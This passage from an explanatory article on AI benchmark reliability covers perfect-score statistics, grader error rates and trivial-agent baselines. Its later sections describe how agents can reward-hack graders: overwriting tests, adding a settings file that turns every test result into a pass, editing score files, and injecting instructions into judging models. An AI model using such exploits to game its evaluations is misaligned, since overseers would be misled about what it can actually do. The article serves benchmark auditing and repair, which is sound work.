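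The two positions are compatible, because a flaw matters most once the score looks final. When models score 60% on a benchmark with leaked answers, people still ask what the models can't do, but at 99% they may stop asking. Flaws and high scores occur together often enough to worry about, since 40 of the 60 benchmarks had documented problems such as contamination, wrong answers or ambiguous questions. MATH-500 is one of them. Given its index of 0.92 and its record of contamination, its top scores can't be used to rank the best models or, without further checks, to establish that they can do the mathematics.

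### What benchmarks can still support

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, argues that they are much better at ranking models than at measuring them. His book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, came out in October 2026. That month, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* summarised his view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

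Hardt sets out the evidence in an earlier essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Much of it comes from ImageNet, an image recognition test that dominated the field in the 2010s. Researchers built ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset of the same size, from noisy web data and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, but accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets.

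Hardt considers the ranking of models the most transferable part of a benchmark result and the level of the score the least. When models tie at a perfect score on a saturated test, the ranking is lost and only the level remains.

Rankings of language models are also less dependable than those of the ImageNet era. Developers train language models on vast amounts of web text, so a weaker model may win because it was trained on more material resembling the test. To correct for this, Hardt proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. When a ranking combines many tasks, adding weak models to the comparison can also change the order of the strongest ones.

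Some decisions depend on how well a model performs rather than how it ranks against others. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* separates scores that developers use to see if a model is improving from scores that outsiders use to decide if it is safe to allow. A saturated test is a poor guide to improvement, but it can still inform the safety decision if the skill is bounded and the test is sound. For example, a hospital that wants software to convert drug doses correctly can use such a test even if five products tie at 100%, as long as the scores reflect real ability.

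Researchers may also be able to learn more from a saturated test by examining how models solved its tasks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) simulated saturation with 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers kept only tasks that the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all solved, and only transcripts in which the newer models had also succeeded, so every model had a perfect score. Another model then compared the transcripts in pairs, and the researchers used its judgments to predict how well each model would do on harder tasks. The prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than from assuming that every new model was as able as the average older one.

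The method is not yet reliable enough to replace a harder test. In mathematics and science, it did no better than that simple assumption in four of the ten periods tested. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which arrived in early 2025 and work through a problem at length before answering. Hiding the reasoning made predictions three to four times worse in coding, cybersecurity and science, and companies with closed models often hide it.

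Hardt sees a more general limit on using models as judges. Models favour their own answers, and researchers can correct for such biases with a small set of answers marked by people. But when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction can no more than double the effective number of human-marked answers. A team with 500 expert-marked answers would get, at most, the precision of 1,000.

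## What can be inferred from a perfect score

A benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks its users care about, so a model can pass every task in it and still fail others of the same kind. How high its failure rate could still be after a perfect score depends on the number of tasks in the test and the grader's error rates. How much to trust the score also depends on what one expected of the model beforehand.

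### How low the true pass rate could be

The usual standard error is zero for a perfect score, as in the saturation index. The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, so it shrinks to a single point.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this happens with real results. They calculated the usual intervals, which are based on the central limit theorem (CLT), for models on a 20-question test of tool use and on the 15 problems of the second AIME 2025 paper. Some intervals had no width, and others extended beyond the possible range of scores. Even in simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

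A better method is to ask how low the true pass rate could be before a perfect score became implausible. If a model passes each task with probability r, independently of the others, its chance of passing all n is r^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives:

r = 0.05^(1/n)

A perfect score puts a one-sided 95% lower bound on a model's pass rate. A model with a pass rate below that bound would get a perfect score less than one time in 20.

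| Tasks, all passed | Lower bound on the pass rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.861 |
| 30 | 0.905 |
| 100 | 0.970 |
| 500 | 0.994 |

If GPT-5.2 attempted each of the 30 AIME problems once, its perfect score is compatible with a pass rate as low as 90.5% on similar problems.

Doctors face the same problem when an operation has not yet harmed anyone. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut: if none of n patients has been harmed and n is more than 30, the risk could be as high as 3/n. The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 100 tasks, it gives a maximum failure rate of 3%, and the exact formula gives 2.95%.

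Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one over the exact method, which tends to give intervals that are too wide. For 20 passes out of 20, the two-sided 95% interval starts at 0.839 with either of the recommended methods and at 0.832 with the exact method. The choice among the three matters far less than avoiding the usual formula, which would start the interval at 1.

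### When the grader makes mistakes

So far, the bound applies to how often the grader passes the model's answers. To find out how often the answers are right, one also needs the grader's error rates. Let:

- p be the share of tasks the model does correctly
- q be the share of tasks the grader passes
- t be the share of right work the grader passes
- f be the share of wrong work the grader passes

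The passes consist of right answers that the grader accepted and wrong answers that it accepted:

q = pt + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives:

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it in the same way and notes that it fails when t equals f. When they are equal, the grader is as likely to pass wrong work as right work, so its verdicts contain no information about which work is right. Researchers now apply the correction to language model judges, for example in Lee, Zeng and colleagues' *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

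If the grader never rejects a correct answer, t is 1. If q is also 1, the formula gives p = (1 − f)/(1 − f) = 1 for any f below 1. Even a very lenient grader rejects some wrong answers, so a model that made mistakes would eventually fail a task if the number of tasks were unlimited.

But 100 tasks may be too few for that to happen. A perfect score on 100 tasks shows only that q is probably at least 0.97. With t = 1 and f = 0.5, the lower bound on p is (0.97 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.94. With f = 0.9, it is only (0.97 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9), or 0.70. With this second grader, a model that gets 30% of tasks wrong would still pass 97% of all tasks on average and have about a 5% chance of passing all 100.

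| Share of wrong work passed (f) | 20 out of 20 | 100 out of 100 | 500 out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

The table gives the lower bound on the share of tasks done correctly. A false-pass rate of 10% barely affects it. A longer test makes up for quite a lot of leniency, but if f is 1, no number of tasks is enough. Lee and colleagues use this as their extreme case, in which a judge that passes everything gives a score of 1 whatever the true accuracy.

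In practice, testers have to estimate t and f by comparing the grader's verdicts with people's verdicts on the same answers, which adds uncertainty. Suppose people mark 50 answers right and 50 wrong, and the grader passes all the right ones and 45 of the wrong ones. For a model that scores 100 out of 100, the 95% interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from about 0.54 to 1. It starts below 0.70 partly because it is two-sided and partly because it allows for errors in the estimates of t and f.

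The correction can produce impossible rates when there are very few marked answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it on a judge that checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, the marked sample contained only three titles that were not in the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

### When a perfect score is too high

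Graders also reject some correct answers, which limits the score an honest model can get. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A flawless model would score about 90% with this judge and would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of passing 100 tasks in a row.

For such a perfect score, the correction formula gives (1 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 1.17, which is impossible for an accuracy. Lee and colleagues' method cuts off values above 1, which is sensible for reporting. But someone checking a suspicious score should look at the value before the cut-off, because a result far above 1 suggests that the error rates are wrong for this model or that something other than ability produced the passes.

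The attainable maximum is the expected score of a solver that does every task correctly, given the benchmark's faulty tasks and false fails. If correct work fails on 5% of tasks, the attainable maximum is 95%. On a test of 100 tasks drawn at random from a large pool with this fault rate, the chance that a flawless solver passes them all is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If an audit has found five such tasks among the 100, the chance is zero, because an honest solver always fails those five.

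A perfect score on a test with known faults is evidence of leaked answers or a lenient grader. The model may have memorised the wrong answers in the key, or the grader may accept any answer on the faulty tasks. There are also two innocent explanations. The model may have misread an ambiguous question the same way its author did, or the auditors may have been wrong to call the task faulty. Both are plausible for one or two tasks but less so for many.

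Faulty questions are common enough to matter. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined 15 popular benchmarks, mostly by sampling a few hundred questions from each. They report errors in about 5% of GSM8K questions and problems with up to 30% of questions in reading-comprehension tests. On four benchmarks, including GSM8K, the share of faulty questions was higher than leading models' reported error rates, so the models must have been marked correct on some faulty questions.

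These fault rates are minimums. The researchers gave each question to several models and inspected it only if at least one model disagreed with the official answer. They would have missed any question where every model matched a wrong official answer, so the highest attainable score may be lower than their figures imply.

Vendrow and colleagues then corrected or removed the faulty questions to make what they call platinum benchmarks, where a score of 100% is possible. In early 2025, none of the leading models they tested got a perfect score on most of these sets. A perfect score on a cleaned set is better evidence of reliability than one on the original, because a model doesn't have to repeat mistakes in the answer key to get it.

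Estimates of the highest attainable score also contain errors. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a caller has finished speaking, puts the accuracy of its test labels at 97.1%. A model that scored much higher would be agreeing with the labellers' mistakes. But the estimate is based on 197 clips checked by one person, who misjudged three of them, so a score of 98% would be weak grounds for suspicion.

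### How suspicious to be

A confidence bound does not account for what people knew before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper about events that have not yet occurred, argues for using that knowledge openly instead of a cautious upper bound. For benchmarks, relevant knowledge includes the model's results on similar tests and the grader's reputation.

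Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a grader is broken and passes everything. Otherwise, it works properly, and they expect the model to pass each task with probability r. A broken grader always produces a perfect score, while a working one does so with probability r^n. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the grader is broken, given a perfect score, is:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × r^n)

Suppose evaluators initially put the chance that the grader is broken at 10%, and the model then scores 100 out of 100. If they expected a pass rate of 0.95, the probability of a perfect score with a working grader, r^n, is only 0.0059, and the chance that the grader is broken rises to about 95%. If they expected 0.99, r^n is 0.366, and the chance rises only to about 23%. With an expected rate of 0.95 and a score of 20 out of 20, it rises to about 24%.

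| Expected pass rate | 20 out of 20 | 100 out of 100 | 500 out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 48% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.95 | 24% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 12% | 23% | 94% |
| 0.999 | 10% | 11% | 15% |

How suspicious a perfect score is therefore depends on the length of the test and how well the model was expected to do. A perfect score is unremarkable on a short test, or from a model that almost never fails such tasks, but it needs an explanation on a long test from a model that usually misses one task in 20. The same calculation applies to any other fault that guarantees a perfect score, such as a leaked answer key.

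The initial 10% is only an illustration, and the result depends on it. If the initial chance of a broken grader is 1%, a score of 100 out of 100 with an expected rate of 0.95 raises that chance to 63%, which is still high enough to justify a check.

The inference also depends on how sure one was about the model's pass rate beforehand. Suppose someone thought it was equally likely to be 0.91 or 0.99. They would also have expected 95% on average, but a score of 100 out of 100 would raise their suspicion only to about 38%, because a pass rate of 0.99 is another good explanation for it. A new model may well be much more capable than the last one, so a surprising score is a reason to inspect the grader before accusing anyone.

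*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same effect outside AI. In one example, an archaeologist wants to know whether a Roman pot found in Britain was made there or in Italy. Before testing, both are equally likely. A laboratory test for British clay gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. But 1% of pots contain an additive that makes the test positive 90% of the time, wherever the pot was made.

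The first few positive results make a British origin more likely, up to about 95% after five tests. After that, each positive result makes it more likely that the pot contains the additive that makes the test useless. After 20 positive results in a row, the probability of a British origin has fallen to about 62%, and it continues to fall towards 50%.

The researchers find the same pattern in police line-ups. If 1% of line-ups are biased against the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. They also cite an ancient Jewish rule under which the court acquitted a defendant whom all the judges had found guilty.

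A score of 99 out of 100 shows that the grader doesn't pass everything, so in this simple model, 99 is more reassuring than 100. But the grader might pass nearly everything, so the false-pass rate still matters.

### Related tasks and changing error rates

These calculations assume that tasks are independent, but benchmarks often contain groups of related ones. A reading test may ask five questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all five wrong. If the questions on each passage always pass or fail together, 100 questions on 20 passages provide only as much evidence as 20 independent questions. The lower bound on the true pass rate after a perfect score then falls from 0.970 to 0.861. A perfect score is also less surprising, so with an expected pass rate of 0.95, the chance of a broken grader is 24% instead of 95%.

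Some researchers adjust the standard error when questions come in groups. This doesn't help with a perfect score, because the adjustment depends on how much results differ from the average, and all the results are the same. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that models the groups gave reliable intervals at every test size.

The correction for grader errors also assumes that t and f stay the same from one set of answers to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs drawn from reviews of scientific papers, and lists this assumption as a limitation. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when the assumption fails.

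Fiedler used judging models to compare Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions whose correct answers were known. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma, with a t − f of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Because the formula divides by t − f, a small value greatly magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Estimating the rates separately for each model removed most of the bias, but the resulting interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

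The false-pass rate can vary with a model's ability too. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write at least 200 solutions for each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They then ran the solutions that passed the original tests through a much larger set of tests. Weaker models' passing solutions were more likely to be wrong. The same was true on a second benchmark, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) later replicated the link between accuracy and false passes on three coding benchmarks.

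Other graders may err in the opposite direction and accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of the automatic graders that developers use in training, and found that a grader's errors change as the model improves. One grader accepted a larger share of wrong answers from a stronger model than from a weaker one. An error rate measured on last year's model may therefore be too high or too low for this year's.

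Repeated attempts cause a further problem. Suppose a model gets each task right half the time, the grader passes 10% of wrong answers, and the model tries again until the grader accepts something. The final score is 100%. Among accepted answers, the share that are right is:

p / (p + (1 − p)f) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 0.91

About 9% of the accepted answers are wrong, and allowing more attempts can't change that because the model stops once an answer passes. For a model that is right only 20% of the time, the share of wrong answers rises to 29%. Applying the correction with q = 1 and f = 0.1 would give p = 1 in both cases. This is a mistake because f is the false-pass rate for a single attempt, and the model had many chances to get wrong work accepted.

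Training against a grader can raise the false-pass rate much further. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the answer, such as a keyword. A model can learn to exploit only the systematic errors, for example by including the keyword. If testers find that a grader passes 10% of ordinary wrong answers, a score of 100 out of 100 supports a lower bound of about 0.97 on the model's true accuracy. But if the model has learned a trick that always works, the grader passes all of its wrong answers, and the same score supports no lower bound.

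## Testing the grader with answers that should fail

The quickest way to find out whether a grader accepts wrong answers is to submit blank answers, random guesses and deliberate mistakes, and see whether any pass. The tester should also submit a correct solution, because a grader that rejects everything would otherwise seem to work. In this known-answer check, the tester knows what each verdict should be before running the grader.

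A simple program can produce most of these answers without an AI model. Such a program, called a trivial agent, does no real work and returns nothing, a constant or a random answer. Running one takes little more time than grading its output.

### Which answers to submit

Each kind of answer can expose a different fault:

| Answer | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The grader counts missing work as success. |
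| The same answer every time | One answer is correct too often. If 90% of the scans in a medical test are healthy, always answering "healthy" scores 90%. |
| A random answer | Guessing is too easy. On questions with four options, it scores about 25%. |
| The question, restated | The grader looks for keywords that the question already contains. |
| A correct solution with one mistake added | The grader checks only part of the task. |
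| A correct solution | The task is broken or the grader is too strict. |

Solutions with one mistake often reveal faults in the grader that blank answers don't. Suppose a task asks an agent to cancel one order in a shop's database, and the grader checks only that order. The grader will correctly fail an agent that does nothing, but it will also pass an agent that cancels every order.

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested official graders this way before relying on their verdicts. On SWE-bench Verified, they submitted the official fix for each software problem, an empty fix, and the official fix with one of its added lines removed. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they ran the reference solution in full, cut it short, or corrupted one of its output files. If a verdict differed from the expected one, a person decided which was wrong. On some benchmarks, they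 also deleted single checks from the grader to see if a wrong answer then passed. If none did, they could not tell from their wrong answers whether that check worked.

The answers have to go through the full scoring pipeline, because faults can lie in how its parts work together. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to summarise a book chapter for the WildClawBench benchmark but stopped after reading the file, without writing anything. The benchmark's validity check marked the submission invalid, but the scoring code still gave it full marks.

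### How to read the results

| Correct solution | Wrong answers | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | All fail | The grader works on these cases, but subtler mistakes or tampering might still get through. |
| Passes | Some pass | The grader is lenient, or checks only part of the task. A high score is weak evidence until someone measures how much wrong work gets through. |
| Fails | All fail | The task is broken or the grader is too strict. An honest model can't pass, so a perfect score needs explaining. |
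| Fails | Some pass | The grader checks something other than the task, so its scores mean little in either direction. |

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found that wrong answers could pass their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which agents download and clean trade records. A correct set of records and an invented set with consistent paperwork both scored 0.987, while an empty file with tidy paperwork scored 0.648. The grader compared the number of records with the number the agent had reported, but never compared the records with the true ones.

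The same researchers found that a simple script with no AI model scored 96.8 out of 100, while Claude and Kimi, two leading models, each scored 97.5. The software around the models retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the results, so the models had little left to do. The researchers then gave those jobs to the models and compared the submitted records with the true ones. Eight models then scored between 0 and 0.974.

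OSWorld, which tests how well agents use desktop software, had the opposite problem. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in its web browser section no longer worked because the websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points. Regularly running a correct solution to each task would have exposed the broken ones.

Some metrics give partial credit instead of a pass or fail. For these, *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) proposes a simple rule. If f is the metric, nobody should use it as a headline score unless:

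f(agent that does nothing) + ε ≤ f(reference agent), for some ε > 0

The rule excluded metrics in a project that converts Oracle database code to PostgreSQL, another database system. An empty conversion had scored higher than the real agent on every headline metric published until then. One metric compared the original code's output with the converted code's. Eleven of the first 20 pieces of original code produced no output, so an empty conversion matched them perfectly.

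Developers can also use trivial agents to improve a benchmark before publishing scores. *CogArena* (2026), which puts models through behavioural experiments, includes a script that presses random keys. After an early run, the developers tightened, replaced or dropped four checks that the script passed too easily. In the final version, it passed each check in fewer than half of its sessions. It still averaged 31.3 points, partly because it always got full marks for reaching the end of an experiment. A model's score on this test is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to the script's.

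### An audit of ten agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues' study from July 2025 shows how rarely developers publish such baselines. The researchers surveyed 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI companies had used or that had won academic awards, and assessed ten of them in depth. They combined what they learned with known faults and their own experience to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts:

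- **Task validity** covers the tasks and their setup. For example, can the agent reach the answers, do files from earlier runs remain, and can a reference program solve every task?
- **Outcome validity** covers the grader. For a text comparison, can an agent pass by listing every possible answer? For a database check, does the grader notice unwanted changes?
- **Reporting** covers what the developers disclose, including known flaws, statistical uncertainty and the scores of simple baselines.

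Nine of the ten benchmarks did not report a score for a trivial agent. The exception was GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, which reported results for a search engine.

Testing τ-bench with an agent that does nothing would have shown how many tasks such an agent can pass. In some tasks, the customer wants something the company's rules forbid, and the agent should refuse. For these tasks, the grader checks only that the database is unchanged, so an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored lower on the airline tasks, at 35%.

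A second trivial agent, which replied with the entire database, passed 40% of the airline tasks. A few tasks require a particular piece of text in the reply, and the grader accepted replies that included that text along with everything else in the database.

On SWE-Lancer, by contrast, the agent scored 100% because it could overwrite the tests. An agent that did nothing would not have revealed this flaw, because the unrepaired software would still fail the original tests. Finding it required asking what an agent could change.

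Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, the benchmark of attacks on web software, which some of them had helped build. Correcting the faulty check for pause commands cut the overestimate of agents' performance by about 33 percentage points. In trial runs, the researchers noticed that agents always passed the test for another kind of attack, which requires tricking a website into contacting a forbidden server. The agents could pass by contacting the server themselves, without attacking the website. Blocking that route lowered success rates by another 10%.

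### What a trivial agent's score bounds

A trivial agent's score limits how much evidence a model's score provides. Suppose an agent that does nothing passes a share b of the tasks, and a model passes a share s. The share of tasks that the model passed and the trivial agent failed is:

- at least s − b, or zero if that is negative
- at most s or 1 − b, whichever is smaller

With b at 38%, a model that scores 60% must have passed some tasks that the trivial agent failed, and these make up between 22% and 60% of the benchmark. For a model that scores 100%, they make up exactly 62%. That model may also have handled the other 38% properly, by looking up the ticket and explaining the rule to the customer, but we can't tell from the score.

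Subtracting 38 points from every model's score would be wrong, because real agents can fail tasks that a trivial agent passes by changing the database when they should have left it alone. The GPT-4o agent must have failed some of these tasks, since it scored only 35%.

A trivial agent's score is also only a lower limit on how much worthless work the grader accepts, because different trivial agents may pass different tasks. If a blank answer passes 20% of the tasks, a constant answer passes 15%, and 5% of the tasks accept both, then 30% accept at least one. A score of zero shows only that the grader rejects that agent's kind of non-answer.

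Some developers rescale scores to account for the baseline. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can build cheap tools for processing large datasets, reports the share of the possible improvement that each model achieves:

(s − b) / (a − b)

Here a is the score the official answers receive. If a is 1 and b is 0.38, a score of 0.60 becomes about 0.35. Rescaling makes middling scores easier to interpret but doesn't help with a perfect score, which stays at 1 whatever the baseline.

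### Which flaws remain

The developers of τ-bench have since released revised versions, but some faults remain. *τ²-Bench* (2025) split grading into separate checks of the database, the agent's actions and what the agent tells the customer. A later version, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) notes that these changes did not revise the ambiguous company rules.

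An agent that does nothing may still pass after a revision, so testers should rerun the trivial agents on each new version. They should run them on every task, because a grader can work on one task and fail on another.

A stricter grader could require the agent to look up the ticket and tell the customer why it can't be changed, so an agent that did nothing would fail. Anyone judging a SWE-Lancer score should ask which version of the benchmark the tester used and whether the agent could write to the test files.

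### BenchJack's search for exploits

In May 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, automated the search for flaws like the one in SWE-Lancer. Their paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describes BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to look for ways to get a high score without doing any tasks. An agent that scores this way is an elaborate kind of trivial agent, and a sound grader should give it zero.

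The researchers reviewed known cases of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task, and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes:

| Flaw | Example from the audit |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share an environment | SWE-bench Verified runs its tests in the same container as the agent's code. |
| The agent can reach the answers | NetArena, a test of network management, published 5,000 questions with their answers. |
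| The grader runs the agent's text as code | AgentBench, a collection of varied tasks, did this with some database answers. |
| The answer can give instructions to a judging model | WebArena inserted the agent's answer into the judge's instructions without marking it off. |
| The text comparison is too loose | On WebArena, one long list of numbers and common words matches many short answers. |
| The scoring logic has gaps | On MLE-bench, a set of machine learning contests, a crash during scoring did not count as a failure. |
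| The grader trusts results the agent could have written | FrontierSWE, a set of long programming jobs, reads the score from a file that the agent can edit. |
| The agent has unnecessary permissions | AgentBench ran part of its system with full administrator rights. |

BenchJack first maps how the benchmark runs, lists the tasks and finds the points where the agent's output reaches the grader. It then searches the code for the eight kinds of flaw and records where each one is and how serious it looks. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it through the benchmark's official entry point, and revises it until the score stops rising. The exploit must not alter the benchmark before the run, and it is supposed to use only information and actions available to a model during the evaluation.

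Wang and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten popular benchmarks. It reported 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for every benchmark, with near-perfect scores on nine. On SWE-bench Verified, the exploit passed all 500 tasks by adding a settings file that changed every test result to a pass. The working exploits are stronger evidence than the count of 219, because some of the flaws can't raise a score on their own.

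Zhu and colleagues had found no vulnerabilities in SWE-bench Verified's implementation a year earlier, although they criticised its tests as incomplete. The Berkeley team's earlier audit also missed some of what BenchJack later found. The team's exploits scored 73% on OSWorld, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026). A month later, BenchJack's exploit passed every OSWorld task. An audit that finds no flaw, or only a partial one, therefore doesn't prove that a benchmark is secure.

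### Repairing the benchmarks

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch each benchmark, and ran BenchJack again on the patched version. The patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones:

| Benchmark | Tasks exploited before patching | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% |
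| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |

The last four benchmarks in the table had better designs, and the researchers patched them in three rounds. The share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit fell below 10% on all four, reaching zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The paper's summary describes this as a drop from near 100% on all four, but AgentBench started at 33%.

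Patches worked best when the agent could not write the data that the grader reads. If the agent and the grader run in the same place with the same permissions, the agent can usually find another way to change the result. On Terminal-Bench, for instance, the patched grader protected the channel that carried the test results, but the agent could still replace the program that produced them. Fixing this requires a new design, such as running the tests in a separate container.

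A trivial agent could carry out two of the remaining exploits. On OSWorld, an agent could wait three times and then declare the task impossible, which is the right answer on some tasks. On WebArena, one fixed answer containing a thousand numbers and a few common words passed 6% of the tasks. Zhu and colleagues had criticised WebArena's loose text matching in 2025, and it was still a problem after the first patch.

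A result of zero means only that BenchJack found no exploit. A stronger attacker might still find one. A zero also doesn't show that the grader still accepts correct work. One patch to OSWorld gives a score of zero on any task where the grader reads the expected answer from the agent's own machine. This blocks cheating, but an honest agent can't pass those tasks either. Developers should rerun the correct solutions after every patch.

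### Does an exploitable benchmark mean that models cheated?

These audits show that someone could get a perfect score without doing the tasks, not that any published score was obtained that way. BenchJack could study the source code and refine its exploits over many attempts, while a model under test may have little information about the grader and no reason to attack it. Some exploits also depend on how the tester sets up the run. The one for MLE-bench downloads public data to work out the hidden answers, so it fails without internet access. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the research group Epoch AI runs that benchmark, reports that the group's setup blocks network access to prevent cheating. Blocking access would not stop the exploit that changes the test results, however.

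At least one of the reported exploits goes beyond what a model could normally do. On some WebArena tasks, the program acting as the agent also answered the calls to the judging model, so it approved its own work. WebArena's 100% is therefore a poor guide to what a model could score by cheating in a normal run.

The size of a published score also helps show whether a model cheated. A model that used an exploit covering every task would score about 100%, so a score of 70% makes such an exploit unlikely, although the model may have cheated on a few tasks. A perfect score could come from such an exploit or from a broken grader, and both explanations are more plausible the less likely an honest model was to get a perfect score.

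The objection doesn't apply to false passes that involve no cheating. The agent that stopped before writing its WildClawBench summary did not attack the grader, and neither does an agent that gives up on a τ-bench task. Grader faults that let these failures pass can raise a model's score whether or not it cheats, and a known-answer check reveals them in either case.

A high score on a benchmark with such flaws is therefore not enough to show that a model did the tasks. But the audits don't show how much of any published score is false, or which models would fall in the rankings if the flaws were fixed. NIST, the US standards agency, has confirmed cases of cheating in its own past evaluations. To find out whether an agent cheated in a particular run, someone has to read the record of what it did, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues.

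## Measuring how often the grader accepts wrong work

Known-answer checks show that a grader can accept wrong work, but not how often it accepts a real model's mistakes. Models rarely submit blank answers and usually make plausible mistakes, such as a fix that works for most inputs. Whether these mistakes pass depends on how the grader checks answers. Common grading methods are text comparisons, unit tests, randomised tests, checks of the final state and models used as judges, and researchers have measured errors in all of them.

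### Text comparison

The simplest graders compare the model's answer with a stored one. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, does this in three ways. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a later benchmark, uses the same scoring rules and describes them. Exact matching requires the two texts to be identical. Substring matching requires the stored answer to appear somewhere in the reply. Fuzzy matching uses a language model to judge whether the two texts mean the same thing.

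Exact matching mostly causes false fails, such as rejecting "25 dollars" when the stored answer is "$25". Substring matching mostly causes false passes. If the stored answer is "10", it accepts "100", "not 10" and a list of every number up to 50. WebArena uses substring matching on 176 tasks and exact matching on 45, according to *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper about a web agent.

Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena overstated agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. One cause was substring matching, which accepted any reply that contained the expected answer, regardless of what else it contained. Another was that the judging model accepted blank replies on tasks where the right answer was "N/A".

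Testers can tighten a text comparison by first putting both answers into a standard form. The grader in *TimeWarp* (2026), another test of web agents, ignores capitals, accents and stray punctuation, and can read "thirteen" as a number. It matches only whole words, so "10" no longer matches "100".

ServiceNow, a software company, maintains a repaired version of WebArena. Its developers reviewed all 812 tasks, removed substring matching and required agents to reply in a fixed format with a separate field for each value. The new grader treats "Jan" and "January" as the same month. *WebArena Verified*, the paper on this version, reports about 11% fewer false fails for the one agent tested. The developers also expect fewer false passes, but ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, the guide to the software, gives no figure.

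### Unit tests

A unit test runs a piece of software on chosen inputs and checks the results. Each task in SWE-bench Verified is a real problem report from an open-source project, and the model writes a patch (a change to the code) to fix the problem. The grader then runs tests from the project, including those its developers wrote for their own fix. Because the developers wrote these tests only to confirm that fix, the tests can miss mistakes in other patches or require details of the original fix that aren't in the problem report.

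One task asks for a curve-fitting function that can handle missing data in two variables, x and y. The original test covers only cases where both are missing, so one agent's patch passed even though it crashed when only x was missing. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports this example. The researchers had a language model write extra tests and ran them on both the official fix and the agents' patches. When the results differed, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests were at fault.

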